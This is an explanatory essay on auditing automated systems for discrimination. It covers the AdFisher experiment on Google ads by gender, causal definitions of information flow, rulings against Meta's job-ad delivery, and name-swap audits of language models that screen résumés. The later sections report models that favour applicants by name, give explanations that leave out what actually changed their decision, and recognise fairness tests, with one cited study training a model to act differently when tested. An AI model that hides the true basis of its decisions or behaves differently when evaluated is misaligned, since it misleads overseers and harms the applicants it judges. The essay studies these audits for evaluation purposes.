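*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) describes an experiment of this kind, run on Google in May 2014. Two of the three researchers, Anupam Datta and Michael Carl Tschantz, later helped write the causal definition. The protected input was the gender entry on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could view and edit what Google had inferred about them. Compared with simulated users marked male, those marked female saw far fewer ads for a coaching service that advertised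 "$200k+" executive jobs.

### Why one pair of page views proves little

The Google ads shown on a news page can depend on advertisers' bids and budgets as well as on what Google knows about the visitor, but a tester sees only the ads. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) opened a Chicago Tribune page in two browsers at once and reloaded it 200 times in each, at one-minute intervals. Each browser received certain kinds of ads for a while, then other kinds. A tester who loaded the page once as a man and once as a woman might therefore see different ads only because the two browsers were in different phases.

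Simulated users also affect one another. In a second test, a browser that had visited car websites collected ads, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside seven other browsers. It received 37 different ads over five rounds alone and 25 over five rounds with the others. The researchers ran the test four times, and the browser received a wider range of ads alone each time. One plausible reason is that all the browsers draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

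The tester also cannot reset Google's system between queries, as they could a program on their own computer. By the time of the second query, the system has already processed the first one, along with everything that other users and advertisers did in the meantime.

### Information flow is a causal effect

Tschantz and colleagues asked what a tester can prove about such a system without seeing its code. Computer scientists had long studied information flow, or whether a secret input can influence a visible output, but mostly by analysing programs they had access to. They formally defined the absence of such a flow as noninterference.

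The 2014 paper connects this standard to Pearl's theory of causes. Let G be the sequence of gender entries a system receives up to some moment, L the sequence of all its other inputs, and O the sequence of ads it shows. Information flows from gender to the ads if and only if there are two sequences g₁ and g₂, and some sequence ℓ of other inputs, for which

Pr[O | do(G = g₁), do(L = ℓ)] ≠ Pr[O | do(G = g₂), do(L = ℓ)]

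In words, changing gender while holding everything else fixed changes the probabilities of the ads. The proof represents the system as structural equations in which each output depends on the inputs received so far. In this form, the computer scientist's definition of information flow is equivalent to Pearl's definition of an effect. Researchers can therefore test for such a flow with the experimental methods used in drug trials.

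Fixing the other inputs, ℓ, is difficult for Google because they include advertisers' bids, which a tester can neither see nor control. Tschantz and colleagues therefore study Google and its advertisers as a single system, so that the bids become messages inside it. The experiment can then show that gender affects the ads, but not whether Google or an advertiser is responsible.

Their other main result is that any method that ever reports a flow, or the absence of one, can be wrong. Suppose a method reports a flow after a session in which a "female" browser saw a nursing ad and a "male" browser saw an ad for executives. A system that plays a fixed list of ads, the nursing ad and then the executive one, could produce the same session. The method would report a flow here too, although this system ignores its inputs. A method that reports the absence of a flow can also be wrong, because some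 other system could produce the same session and still react to an entry the tester never tried.

The result also applies to Italian car insurance. Two different quotes prove an effect only if we assume the website gives consistent answers, and the auditors' repeated queries could support that assumption but not prove it.

Randomization makes the fixed list much less plausible as an explanation. If a coin flip decides which browsers have "female" entered as the gender, the list can match the entries only by luck. With many browsers, a match is very unlikely, and the tester can calculate its probability but can't rule it out completely.

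### How AdFisher ran the experiment

Datta and colleagues wrote a program called AdFisher to automate such experiments. It controls browser agents, which are copies of Firefox that follow a script and stand in for users. In the gender experiment, it went through these steps:

1. It started ten agents on one computer, with no browsing history or cookies.
2. It chose five at random to select "female" on the Ad Settings page. The other five selected "male".
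3. All ten visited the 100 most popular employment websites, according to the ranking service Alexa.
4. Once all of them had finished, they opened the Times of India and repeatedly reloaded the page, recording the title and web address of each Google text ad.
5. AdFisher repeated all this with new agents until it had run 100 groups of ten.

The run took 45 hours and collected 43,393 ads. The researchers set gender directly because it is hard to signal clearly through browsing. In an earlier test by Tschantz and colleagues, browsers had to keep visiting sites popular with one sex for about 30 hours before Google inferred a gender. Visiting those sites might also have affected the ads for reasons other than the inferred gender.

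Each group of ten is a block, a set of nearly identical agents that run at the same time. The researchers' equipment could run only ten agents at once, and comparing agents from different days would have mixed the effect of gender with changes in the ads. AdFisher therefore compared agents only within their own block, then combined the results.

The experiment also needed a way to choose which difference to test. The agents saw hundreds of different ads, and some would show a big gap between men and women by chance. To avoid mistaking such a gap for a real effect, AdFisher searched for a pattern in one part of the data and tested it on the rest.

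AdFisher used 900 agents to train a classifier, a program that predicts an agent's gender setting from its ads. The classifier was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as Austria's job-seeker score. It gave each ad a weight, multiplied that weight by the number of times the agent was shown the ad, and added up the results. The sign of the total determined the prediction. AdFisher then applied the classifier to the remaining 100 agents. It classified 93 of them correctly, compared with the roughly 50 expected if gender had no effect on the ads.

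### A permutation test by hand

AdFisher used a permutation test to judge whether a score like this could be due to chance. The test assumes that the gender setting had no effect, so each agent would have received the same ads under either setting. The tester can therefore shuffle the gender labels among the agents and count how often this gives a score at least as large as the real one.

For an invented example, take a block of four agents. A and B said "male" and saw the coaching ad 9 and 7 times. C and D said "female" and saw it 2 times and 0 times. The male agents are ahead by 14. There are six ways to choose which two agents carry the label "male":

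| Agents labelled male | Their ads | The other agents' ads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (actual) | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| A and C | 11 | 7 | +4 |
| A and D | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B and C | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B and D | 7 | 11 | −4 |
| C and D | 2 | 16 | −14 |

The p-value is the share of labellings that give a difference at least as large as the actual one. Here it is 1 in 6, or 17%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. The actual split is already the most extreme one possible, so this block alone cannot give a significant result.

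Suppose a second block runs that evening, when the coaching service is buying many more ads. The male agents see 29 and 27 of them, and the female agents 22 and 20. The men are again ahead by 14, which makes 28 in total. There are now 6 × 6 = 36 ways to relabel the agents within their blocks, and only the actual one gives 28, so the p-value is 1 in 36, or 2.8%.

If the tester ignored the blocks and mixed all eight agents, there would be 70 ways to label four of them male. In 15 of these, the men would be ahead by 28 or more, mostly because the label had gone to agents from the busy evening. The p-value would rise to 21%, and the tester would miss the effect.

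AdFisher's version has the same structure but uses the number of correct guesses instead of the difference in ads. The 100 test agents formed ten blocks of ten, and each block can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. That gives about 10²⁴ possible labellings, too many to check, so AdFisher drew a million at random.

Datta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000053. This is the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, calculated from a million random labellings, none of which did as well as the actual one. The true p-value could be much smaller. They then multiplied the reported value by five, giving an adjusted p-value of 0.0000265, because they had run five gender experiments and each one raised the probability of getting a striking result by chance.

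The permutation test stays valid when agents affect one another, because it relies only on the random assignment. More familiar tests can give badly wrong results in this situation. Tschantz and colleagues repeated a 20-run experiment on car ads but treated both groups of browsers the same, so any significant difference would be a false positive. A chi-squared test, which assumes the ads are independent, produced 12 significant differences, while the permutation tests produced one each.

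### The $200,000 jobs

The two ads that most strongly indicated a male agent came from the same career coaching service and were titled "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only" and "Find Next $200k+ Job". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. They made up about 8.6% of the ads shown to male agents and 1.5% of those shown to female agents. The more common of the two reached 402 male agents and 60 female agents.

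The ads that best indicated a female agent included ads for a general job-listing service and a Toyota parts dealer, and a hiring ad for the charity Goodwill. The female group saw the Goodwill ad 121 times, compared with 39 times for the male group.

Since the agents differed systematically only in their gender setting, these figures are strong evidence of a direct effect. The effect is less obviously adverse than a refused loan, because the ads were for coaching rather than actual vacancies. Datta and colleagues do not claim that anyone broke a law, and they note that Google's policies allowed it to choose ads by gender. They still consider the result unjust, because encouraging mostly men to pursue highly paid jobs could widen the pay gap. That view is reasonable. However, one advertiser accounts for most of the difference between the groups, so the experiment shows little about job ads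 in general.

### Four experiments without a significant result

The other four gender experiments had the same number of agents, but none produced a significant difference.

| Sites visited beforehand | Ads collected from | Correct guesses out of 100 | Unadjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job sites | Times of India, May | 93 | 0.0000053 |
| Job sites | The Guardian, July | 57 | 0.12 |
| Job sites and the ten most popular US sites | Times of India, July | 56 | 0.14 |
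| Job sites | Times of India, July | 55 | 0.20 |
| None | Times of India, May | 48 | 0.77 |

The July repeat on the Times of India is the most informative of the four. One of the coaching service's two ads no longer appeared, and the other appeared only 48 times, always to male agents, compared with 2,170 times for the pair in May.

AdFisher had little chance of detecting such a rare ad. The 48 appearances were spread over 15 of the 500 male agents, so only one or two of the 50 male agents in a typical test set would have seen it. A classifier that recognised those agents perfectly and guessed the rest would get about 51 out of 100 right. To reach significance it needs about 60. (In an AdFisher experiment on a different topic, 59 correct guesses gave a p-value of 0.053.)

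Datta and colleagues suggest that a longer run might have established the effect, but a test aimed at this one ad might have done so with the existing data. If the setting had no effect, each of the 15 agents was as likely to be female as male, and the chance that all 15 were male is at most 1 in 32,768. The May result would have justified choosing this test in advance, but nobody did, and a test chosen after seeing the data deserves less trust.

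A null result can also arise because the system detected the experiment. All the agents used the same internet address, and Google might have noticed this and stopped tailoring their ads. The effect may also depend on conditions the tester did not create, such as a different browsing history, or on an advertiser who was not buying ads that week. The four experiments therefore leave open whether gender affected the ads. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that testing from outside can never establish noninterference. A researcher would need a theory of how the system works and a proof based on that theory.

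The positive result shows only that the gender setting affected these agents' ads in May 2014. The agents were not a random sample of Google's users. Real users have years of browsing history, which might make the gender setting matter less.

### Which party caused the difference

In the Finnish loan case, one company collected the data, applied the score and refused the loan. Several parties influence which ad appears on a news page, and any of them could have made the choice depend on gender.

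The coaching service may have asked Google to favour men, though it probably did not exclude women altogether, since female agents saw its ads 318 times in May. Google's software may have shown the ads to men more often because it predicted that men were more likely to click. Or other advertisers may have caused the difference. Suppose the coaching service bids 2 cents to show its ad to anyone, while a clothing shop bids 3 cents for women and 1 cent for men. If the highest bid wins, men see the coaching ad and women see the clothing ad. The coaching service treats everyone alike and the auction rule does not use gender, yet changing the gender setting changes the ad.

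In that example, the combined system of Google and its advertisers fails noninterference. The auction alone passes because it gives the same result for the same bids. Whether there is direct discrimination therefore depends on what the tester includes in the system. The combined system is what matters to a woman who never sees the ad, but a court has to identify a particular defendant.

Datta and colleagues would blame both Google and the advertiser if Google had made it easy for the advertiser to discriminate, and Google alone if it had decided to target men without being asked. They also consider an advertiser who gets around Google's safeguards by targeting things that correlate with gender. This seems unlikely to explain their result, because the male and female agents had visited the same job sites. They suspect that Google had lost control of a huge automated system. They could not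 tell from outside which explanation was right, but they point out that Google and the advertiser each have enough information to check the other.

An outsider can test whether an advertiser's targeting explains a gender gap by buying a job ad without specifying a gender. If the ad is still shown mostly to men, the advertiser's targeting is not the reason.

### Facebook's delivery of job ads

The campaign group Global Witness did this on Facebook, whose owner, Meta, does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. The group paid to advertise real vacancies and let Facebook's delivery system choose the audience. In the results it sent to British regulators, men made up 96% of the audience for a mechanic ad and 75% for a pilot ad, while women made up 95% for a nursery nurse ad and 77% for a psychologist ad. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026),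 a lawyer for one of the complainants in a later Dutch case told the news agency Anadolu that the vacancies came from the job site Indeed and that the ads had gender-neutral pictures and wording.

Competing bids can hardly explain this pattern. If other advertisers were paying more to reach women, both the mechanic ad and the nursery ad should have gone mostly to men. The difference between the two audiences suggests that Facebook's system was matching each job to the people it predicted would respond.

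But Global Witness did not set anyone's gender. Women and men on Facebook also differ in what they have clicked on, and the system may have relied on those clicks without using the gender entry. The group's figures therefore show only an association between gender and ads. Its test could rule out the advertiser as the party responsible, but it could not show that the gender entry mattered. AdFisher did show that, though not which party was responsible.

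Equality bodies in two countries have ruled against Meta on the basis of this research, and both called the discrimination indirect. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided first, on 18 February 2025. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that Global Witness and the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had asked the Institute whether Meta was discriminating indirectly. The Institute found that the statistics created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut but did not. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

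The label "indirect discrimination" fits the evidence the Institute had. The Institute treated the delivery system as a seemingly neutral practice that learns from users' clicks and has unequal effects. To establish that, the complainants only had to show who saw the ads. A finding of direct discrimination would have required evidence that the gender entry itself changed the delivery.

Meta's acknowledgement that gender data can be part of the algorithm gave some reason to look for such evidence. In its advice to employers, the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) defines direct discrimination as selection based directly on a protected characteristic such as sex. If Facebook's system had learned that men click on mechanic ads and used the gender entry to predict who would click next, that would be direct discrimination under both this definition and the causal one, even though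 the system had learned the pattern from clicks. But Meta's acknowledgement doesn't prove that gender affected who saw the ads, because an input need not affect the output. In Germany's program, for example, religion is an input but doesn't affect the wage tax.

On 10 October 2025, the French Défenseur des droits, a public rights watchdog, ruled on Facebook's job ads. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that it found the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination. Taken literally, treating people differently because of their gender is direct discrimination. The indirect label makes more sense if "because of" covers differences in behaviour that go along with gender, but then the decision does not establish that changing a user's gender entry would change the ads.

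NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the watchdog recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. Whether the discrimination is classed as direct or indirect matters for Meta's defence, because indirect discrimination is easier to justify. Meta might argue that showing ads to the people most likely to respond serves both employers and job-seekers, but it could hardly use that argument if the system selected people by the gender entry itself.

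In the United States, whether discrimination is classed as direct or as disparate impact can decide whether a federal agency investigates it. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of women truck drivers, filed a charge against Meta with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleging gender and age discrimination in how Facebook advertises jobs. The Justice Department had also sued over the delivery of housing ads, and Meta settled by agreeing to develop a new delivery system. But the commission has since turned away from disparate-impact charges, so a complainant who has only audience statistics is unlikely to get much help from it and needs evidence about the effect of the gender entry itself.

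A tester could get this evidence by combining the two designs, buying a job ad without gender targeting and showing it to simulated users whose gender entries were assigned at random. On Facebook this would require many convincing accounts, and new accounts would lack the click histories that may determine much of the ad's delivery. Meta could run a better test. It could sample real occasions on which its system chose an ad, switch the user's recorded gender, keep everything else the same, including the click history and competing bids, and let the system choose again.

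## Language models that screen résumés: changing the applicant's name

Testers could switch the gender entry on Google's Ad Settings page. A résumé usually has no entry for sex or race, but readers often guess both from the name, so researchers who study hiring change the name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) made this method famous by answering help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal, and counted how many employers called back.

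Résumés with white names received about 50% more callbacks. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report the difference as about 3.2 percentage points over a base callback rate of 6.5%. They also describe a larger 2022 experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer.

An employer who received the same résumé from both Emily and Lakisha would notice the duplication, so experiments on employers compare averages over many vacancies. With software, a tester can use paired queries. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions, or prompts. An employer can give it a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. If every request starts a new conversation,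 the model has no record of earlier ones, so a tester can submit the same résumé under any number of names.

Early audits of language models produced conflicting results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured women and minorities, but it also lists studies from 2024 that found penalties against minority applicants. The question of bias in screening software has also reached the courts. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

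### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers prompted each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give an applicant a phone interview. The table shows five of the models, and its middle columns give the number of pairs in which only one applicant got a "yes".

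| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Only the white name | Only the Black name | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.1 for white names | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 for Black names | 15.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 0.7 for Black names | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.1 for Black names | 7.4% |
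| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.2 for Black names | 11.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

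Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because developers changed the training that shapes a model's behaviour. They may be right, but their evidence for the older generation comes from one model. They also note that this model's gap between white and Black names exceeds the 1.6-point gap found among large employers. But the model's answer was "yes" for 91% of applicants, so white names gained little in relative terms. The difference is clearer in its rejections, which were roughly a quarter more common for Black names.

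A gap that favours Black applicants or women is still direct discrimination against the people who lose by it. A small average gap doesn't show that a model is free of direct discrimination. GPT-oss-120b treated the two groups almost equally on average, but its answer differed in 11.7% of pairs. Because it accepted so few applicants, nearly half of those it accepted would have been rejected under the other name in the pair.

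Some of those changes may be noise. Gao and colleagues used temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that identical requests can still get different answers. The auditors of Italian car insurance measured such noise by comparing pairs of identical drivers. Gao and colleagues report no comparable check, so it is unclear how many of the 11.7% depended on the name.

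### Adding a real company

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether telling a model not to discriminate is enough to prevent discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues had found that such a warning worked well in short invented scenarios. Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers and added one of four warnings to every prompt. With a plain prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 points.

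They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These disappeared when the models had to write a short explanation before answering, but gaps returned when the prompt also said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Across all conditions, the average gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

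Meta's page contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, but the gaps remained, and they also appeared with text from the software company Palantir.

Part of the explanation may be that the added text made some models stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the plain prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. A good result with a lenient prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave for a selective employer.

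### Scores, rankings and the order of the list

Results may also depend on the form of the question. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 fictitious profiles per field and gave the profiles to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked applicants in groups of four.

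The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, and the share of "yes" answers differed by 0.2 percentage points. To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases to the triage rankings. The method reliably detected differences of a quarter of a place or more, but not smaller ones.

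These results do not necessarily contradict the other audits. The twelve profiles varied widely in quality, so few of the applicants may have been borderline, and the prompts contained no company description. Also, Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect gaps of less than one point in a single model.

The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order of the list. The applicant named first gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the difference between the two effects was uncertain. A tester who always lists the white name first would mistake this advantage for racial bias, so testers have to rotate the order.

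Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, left out applicants' names and used short passages about community activities to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the prompt forbade ties between two equally qualified applicants, the nine open models tested overwhelmingly picked the one listed first. In comparisons with Anglo applicants, the lower selection rate was only 39% of the higher one, which would fail the 80 percent rule. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of cases and the disparity disappeared.

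Chen and Xiao call the 39% figure spurious. The figure does show that a forced choice is a poor measure of how a model rates applicants. But an employer with one interview slot has to choose between tied applicants, and if its software breaks ties in favour of one group, people in the other group lose interviews.

Another false result came from the way an experiment assigned names. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower after a change in the prompt's wording. But the schedule had mistakenly put Black names on weaker applications, which reintroduced the confounding that name swaps are meant to remove. With the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When the researchers compared scores on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

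Models do not always favour minorities. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymized résumés that contained subtle signs of ethnicity, and found that models ranked Chinese and Caucasian candidates highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. This is one striking comparison among many, but it shows that an audit using only Black and white names can miss large differences. The preference for women extends beyond the United States. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it on Japanese résumés in four of five models, with no significant effect in the fifth.

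### Stated reasons and recognized tests

A model's explanation of its decision may not show that race or gender affected it. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three models that favoured some candidates by race or gender and found no mention of either. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the applicant's name and pronouns were changed. None of its written reasoning mentioned race or gender.

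In one example, a language model evaluated the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended an interview for Williams, and its explanation listed her long experience and transferable skills as strengths and the résumé's format and her government background as minor concerns. It rejected Baker, and its explanation gave his outdated résumé format and government background as the reasons. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so the inconsistency is apparent only when the two are compared.

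In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for such unstated influences. They had seven models decide 1,336 hiring cases and explain their decisions, and counted an influence as unstated if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points and usually without saying so. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related cue in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but it sometimes mentioned a person's background only to call it irrelevant. An explanation that mentions race therefore does not prove that race changed the decision.

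A model might also behave better because it recognizes the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When four applicants had the same résumé and different names, the models described the request as a fairness test 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the résumés also varied in quality, and to zero when there was only one applicant. The figures were much higher when the models chose from a list that included "a test of fairness", probably because the list suggested the answer.

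Evidence is mixed on whether models decide differently when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were under evaluation greatly reduced their bias in a task about betting for charity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, but also a study that found little change in behaviour when models' outputs mentioned being tested. None of these results concerns hiring. An employer can largely avoid the problem by changing the names on its real applications and submitting them one at a time through its normal system.

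### What a name changes

If a model accepts a résumé under the name Emily and rejects the same résumé under the name Lakisha, the name affected the decision. But a name can suggest class, age or foreign birth as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the social class that people associate with a name. The distinction matters in court because Title VII covers race and national origin but not class.

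An invented example shows how the two can mix. Suppose a model accepts the following shares of otherwise identical applicants:

| | Name suggests middle class | Name suggests working class |
|---|---|---|
| Name suggests a white applicant | 60% | 54% |
| Name suggests a Black applicant | 58% | 52% |

An audit that compares middle-class white names with working-class Black names finds a gap of 8 points, of which 2 come from race and 6 from class. A tester can separate the two effects by using names for all four combinations of race and class.

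To fill the cells, the tester needs to know what people associate with each name. Vohra and Ravikiran chose names from a database that Elder and Hayes (2023) had validated with people's ratings of these associations. But these ratings do not show what a language model associates with a name, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure that. A tester could measure it by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess each applicant's race, age and class.

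Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name determines the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender. Its group labels refer to what the names signal, not to anyone's true identity. However, a long list does not help if most of the Black names on it also suggest a lower social class than the white names. Stating other characteristics on the résumé, as Gao and colleagues did with age, can help because the model is then less likely to infer them from the name.

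A tester can also state the applicant's race or gender explicitly. This removes doubt about whether the model inferred the intended race or gender from the name, but résumés rarely state race, and the model may respond differently to an explicit label. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models responded more favorably when race was stated than when dialect implied it.

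Karvonen and Marks found evidence inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average numbers for texts about Black and white people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They then moved the numbers for every résumé to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, usually below 1. The edit also reduced a preference for applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This suggests that the preference had something to do with race. Class could also have played a part, because the direction may partly capture other things the model associates with race.

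### Whether race can vary alone

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, raises an objection that better names would not resolve. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she rejects the idea that researchers can detect discrimination by measuring the effect of race on otherwise identical people. She starts from social constructivism, the view that race is a social category made up of practices, institutions and expectations, not simply a physical trait. On this view, unequal access to schools, jobs and neighbourhoods is part of what it means to be Black in the United States. If we imagine a Black applicant as white but leave her schooling, job history and neighbourhood unchanged, we have changed only some parts of her race, so there may be no "same person of another race" to compare her with.

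Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, use colours to explain the difficulty. Nobody can change a crimson object from red to blue and keep it crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red, not an effect of it. Causal models require modularity, meaning that it must be possible to intervene on one variable without thereby intervening on another. If having a name like Jamal is part of what it is, socially, to be Black, then race and name cannot appear as separate causes in the same model. Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu made the same argument about sex in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

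Hu points out in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) that Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the names Emily and Lakisha, not Katie and Claire. If discrimination were just an irrational reaction to an irrelevant detail, a preference for Katie over Claire would be at least as interesting. Comparing Emily with Lakisha matters because of the history and social meaning behind the names, which an experiment cannot supply.

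The same line on a résumé may also represent a greater achievement for Jamal than for Greg, if Black applicants face more obstacles to getting that degree or job. An employer who scores them equally would pass the audit but might still be treating Jamal unfairly. Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a "thick" concept: calling an act discrimination, like calling it cruel, both describes and condemns it. She argues that to apply the concept, we need an account of what race is and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly in light of it.

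### Perceptions, signals and levels

The most common reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, is that an audit changes the employer's perception of the applicant's race, not the race itself. This avoids having to imagine the applicant living a different life.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond by asking what such a perception contains. In their example, a prosecutor reads an arrested person's file, and perceiving the person as Black may include beliefs about poverty or a criminal record. If it does, holding those beliefs fixed removes part of the effect of perceived race. An analyst may have good reasons to hold them fixed, but those reasons come from a view about fair treatment, not from the definition of a cause.

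Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, raises a different objection to Greiner and Rubin's account, which depends on who perceives the applicant's race and when. He objects that a name-swap experiment can reveal discrimination even if we don't know how many people sat on the hiring committee. He proposes that the experiment manipulates a signal of race. A name is informative about race because the two are linked in the world, and the experimenter uses this link without changing anyone's race. Weinberger argues that race can be socially constructed without being identical to the signals people use to recognize it.

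Treating names as signals of race seems right for most names, but it is harder to defend treating everything on a résumé that way. Mossé and colleagues point out that Weinberger would also have to treat education, social position and subordination as signals of race. That would leave only appearance and ancestry as parts of race itself, which is close to the view that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu reject.

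Mossé and colleagues instead put race and its parts in two separate models. The lower-level model contains details such as appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and work, and the higher-level model contains race. An alignment specifies which combinations of details amount to which race, just as crimson and scarlet both count as red. The higher-level model is a causal abstraction of the lower one if corresponding interventions have the same effect in both. For the bird, repainting a crimson object cyan must have the same effect on pecking as changing "red" to "blue" in the higher-level model. Because race and name are at different levels, nobody has to change one while holding the other fixed.

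An audit relies on this agreement when it uses two résumés to measure an effect of race:

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

The left side is the effect the researcher wants to know, and the right side is what the experiment measures. The two are equal only if changing the name has the same effect as other changes that would alter a person's race under the alignment. Mossé and colleagues allow this to hold approximately. They also require that the people described by the two résumés have a claim to similar treatment. A résumé typical for men named Greg may be unusual for men named Jamal, so the researcher has to argue that comparing these particular men is relevant. Mossé and colleagues do not claim that either condition holds in actual audits.

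Their proposal answers the objection that race cannot appear in a causal model, but whether race has one consistent effect is largely an empirical question. Language models make this easier to study because a tester can change a name, a college or a dialect on the same application. The evidence so far is mixed. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, Black names and historically Black colleges both helped applicants. Research by Hofmann and colleagues suggests that dialect can have a less favourable effect than a stated race. If the same model favoured a Black name but penalized a Black dialect for the same job, averaging the two effects would poorly describe how it treats Black applicants.

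### What remains of the objection for software

The causal definition from *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* avoids the problem of modularity because it intervenes on the system's input rather than on a person's race. In a prompt, "Jamal" and "Howard University" are separate pieces of text, so without relying on any theory of race, a tester can replace the name, leave the university unchanged, and check whether the output changes. If the new name changes how the model processes "Howard University", that is part of the name's effect on the output, and the test rightly includes it.

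The objection has more force when the tester calls the result racial discrimination. If a form has a box for race, the tester knows which input is protected. On a résumé, the tester has to argue that the name stands for race, which requires the kind of social knowledge that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu describe. An employer can avoid this argument by adopting the stricter rule that changing the name must not change the decision. This rule would also forbid preferring Katie to Claire, which the law allows, but a model that satisfies it cannot use a name to favour any race, sex, class or age.

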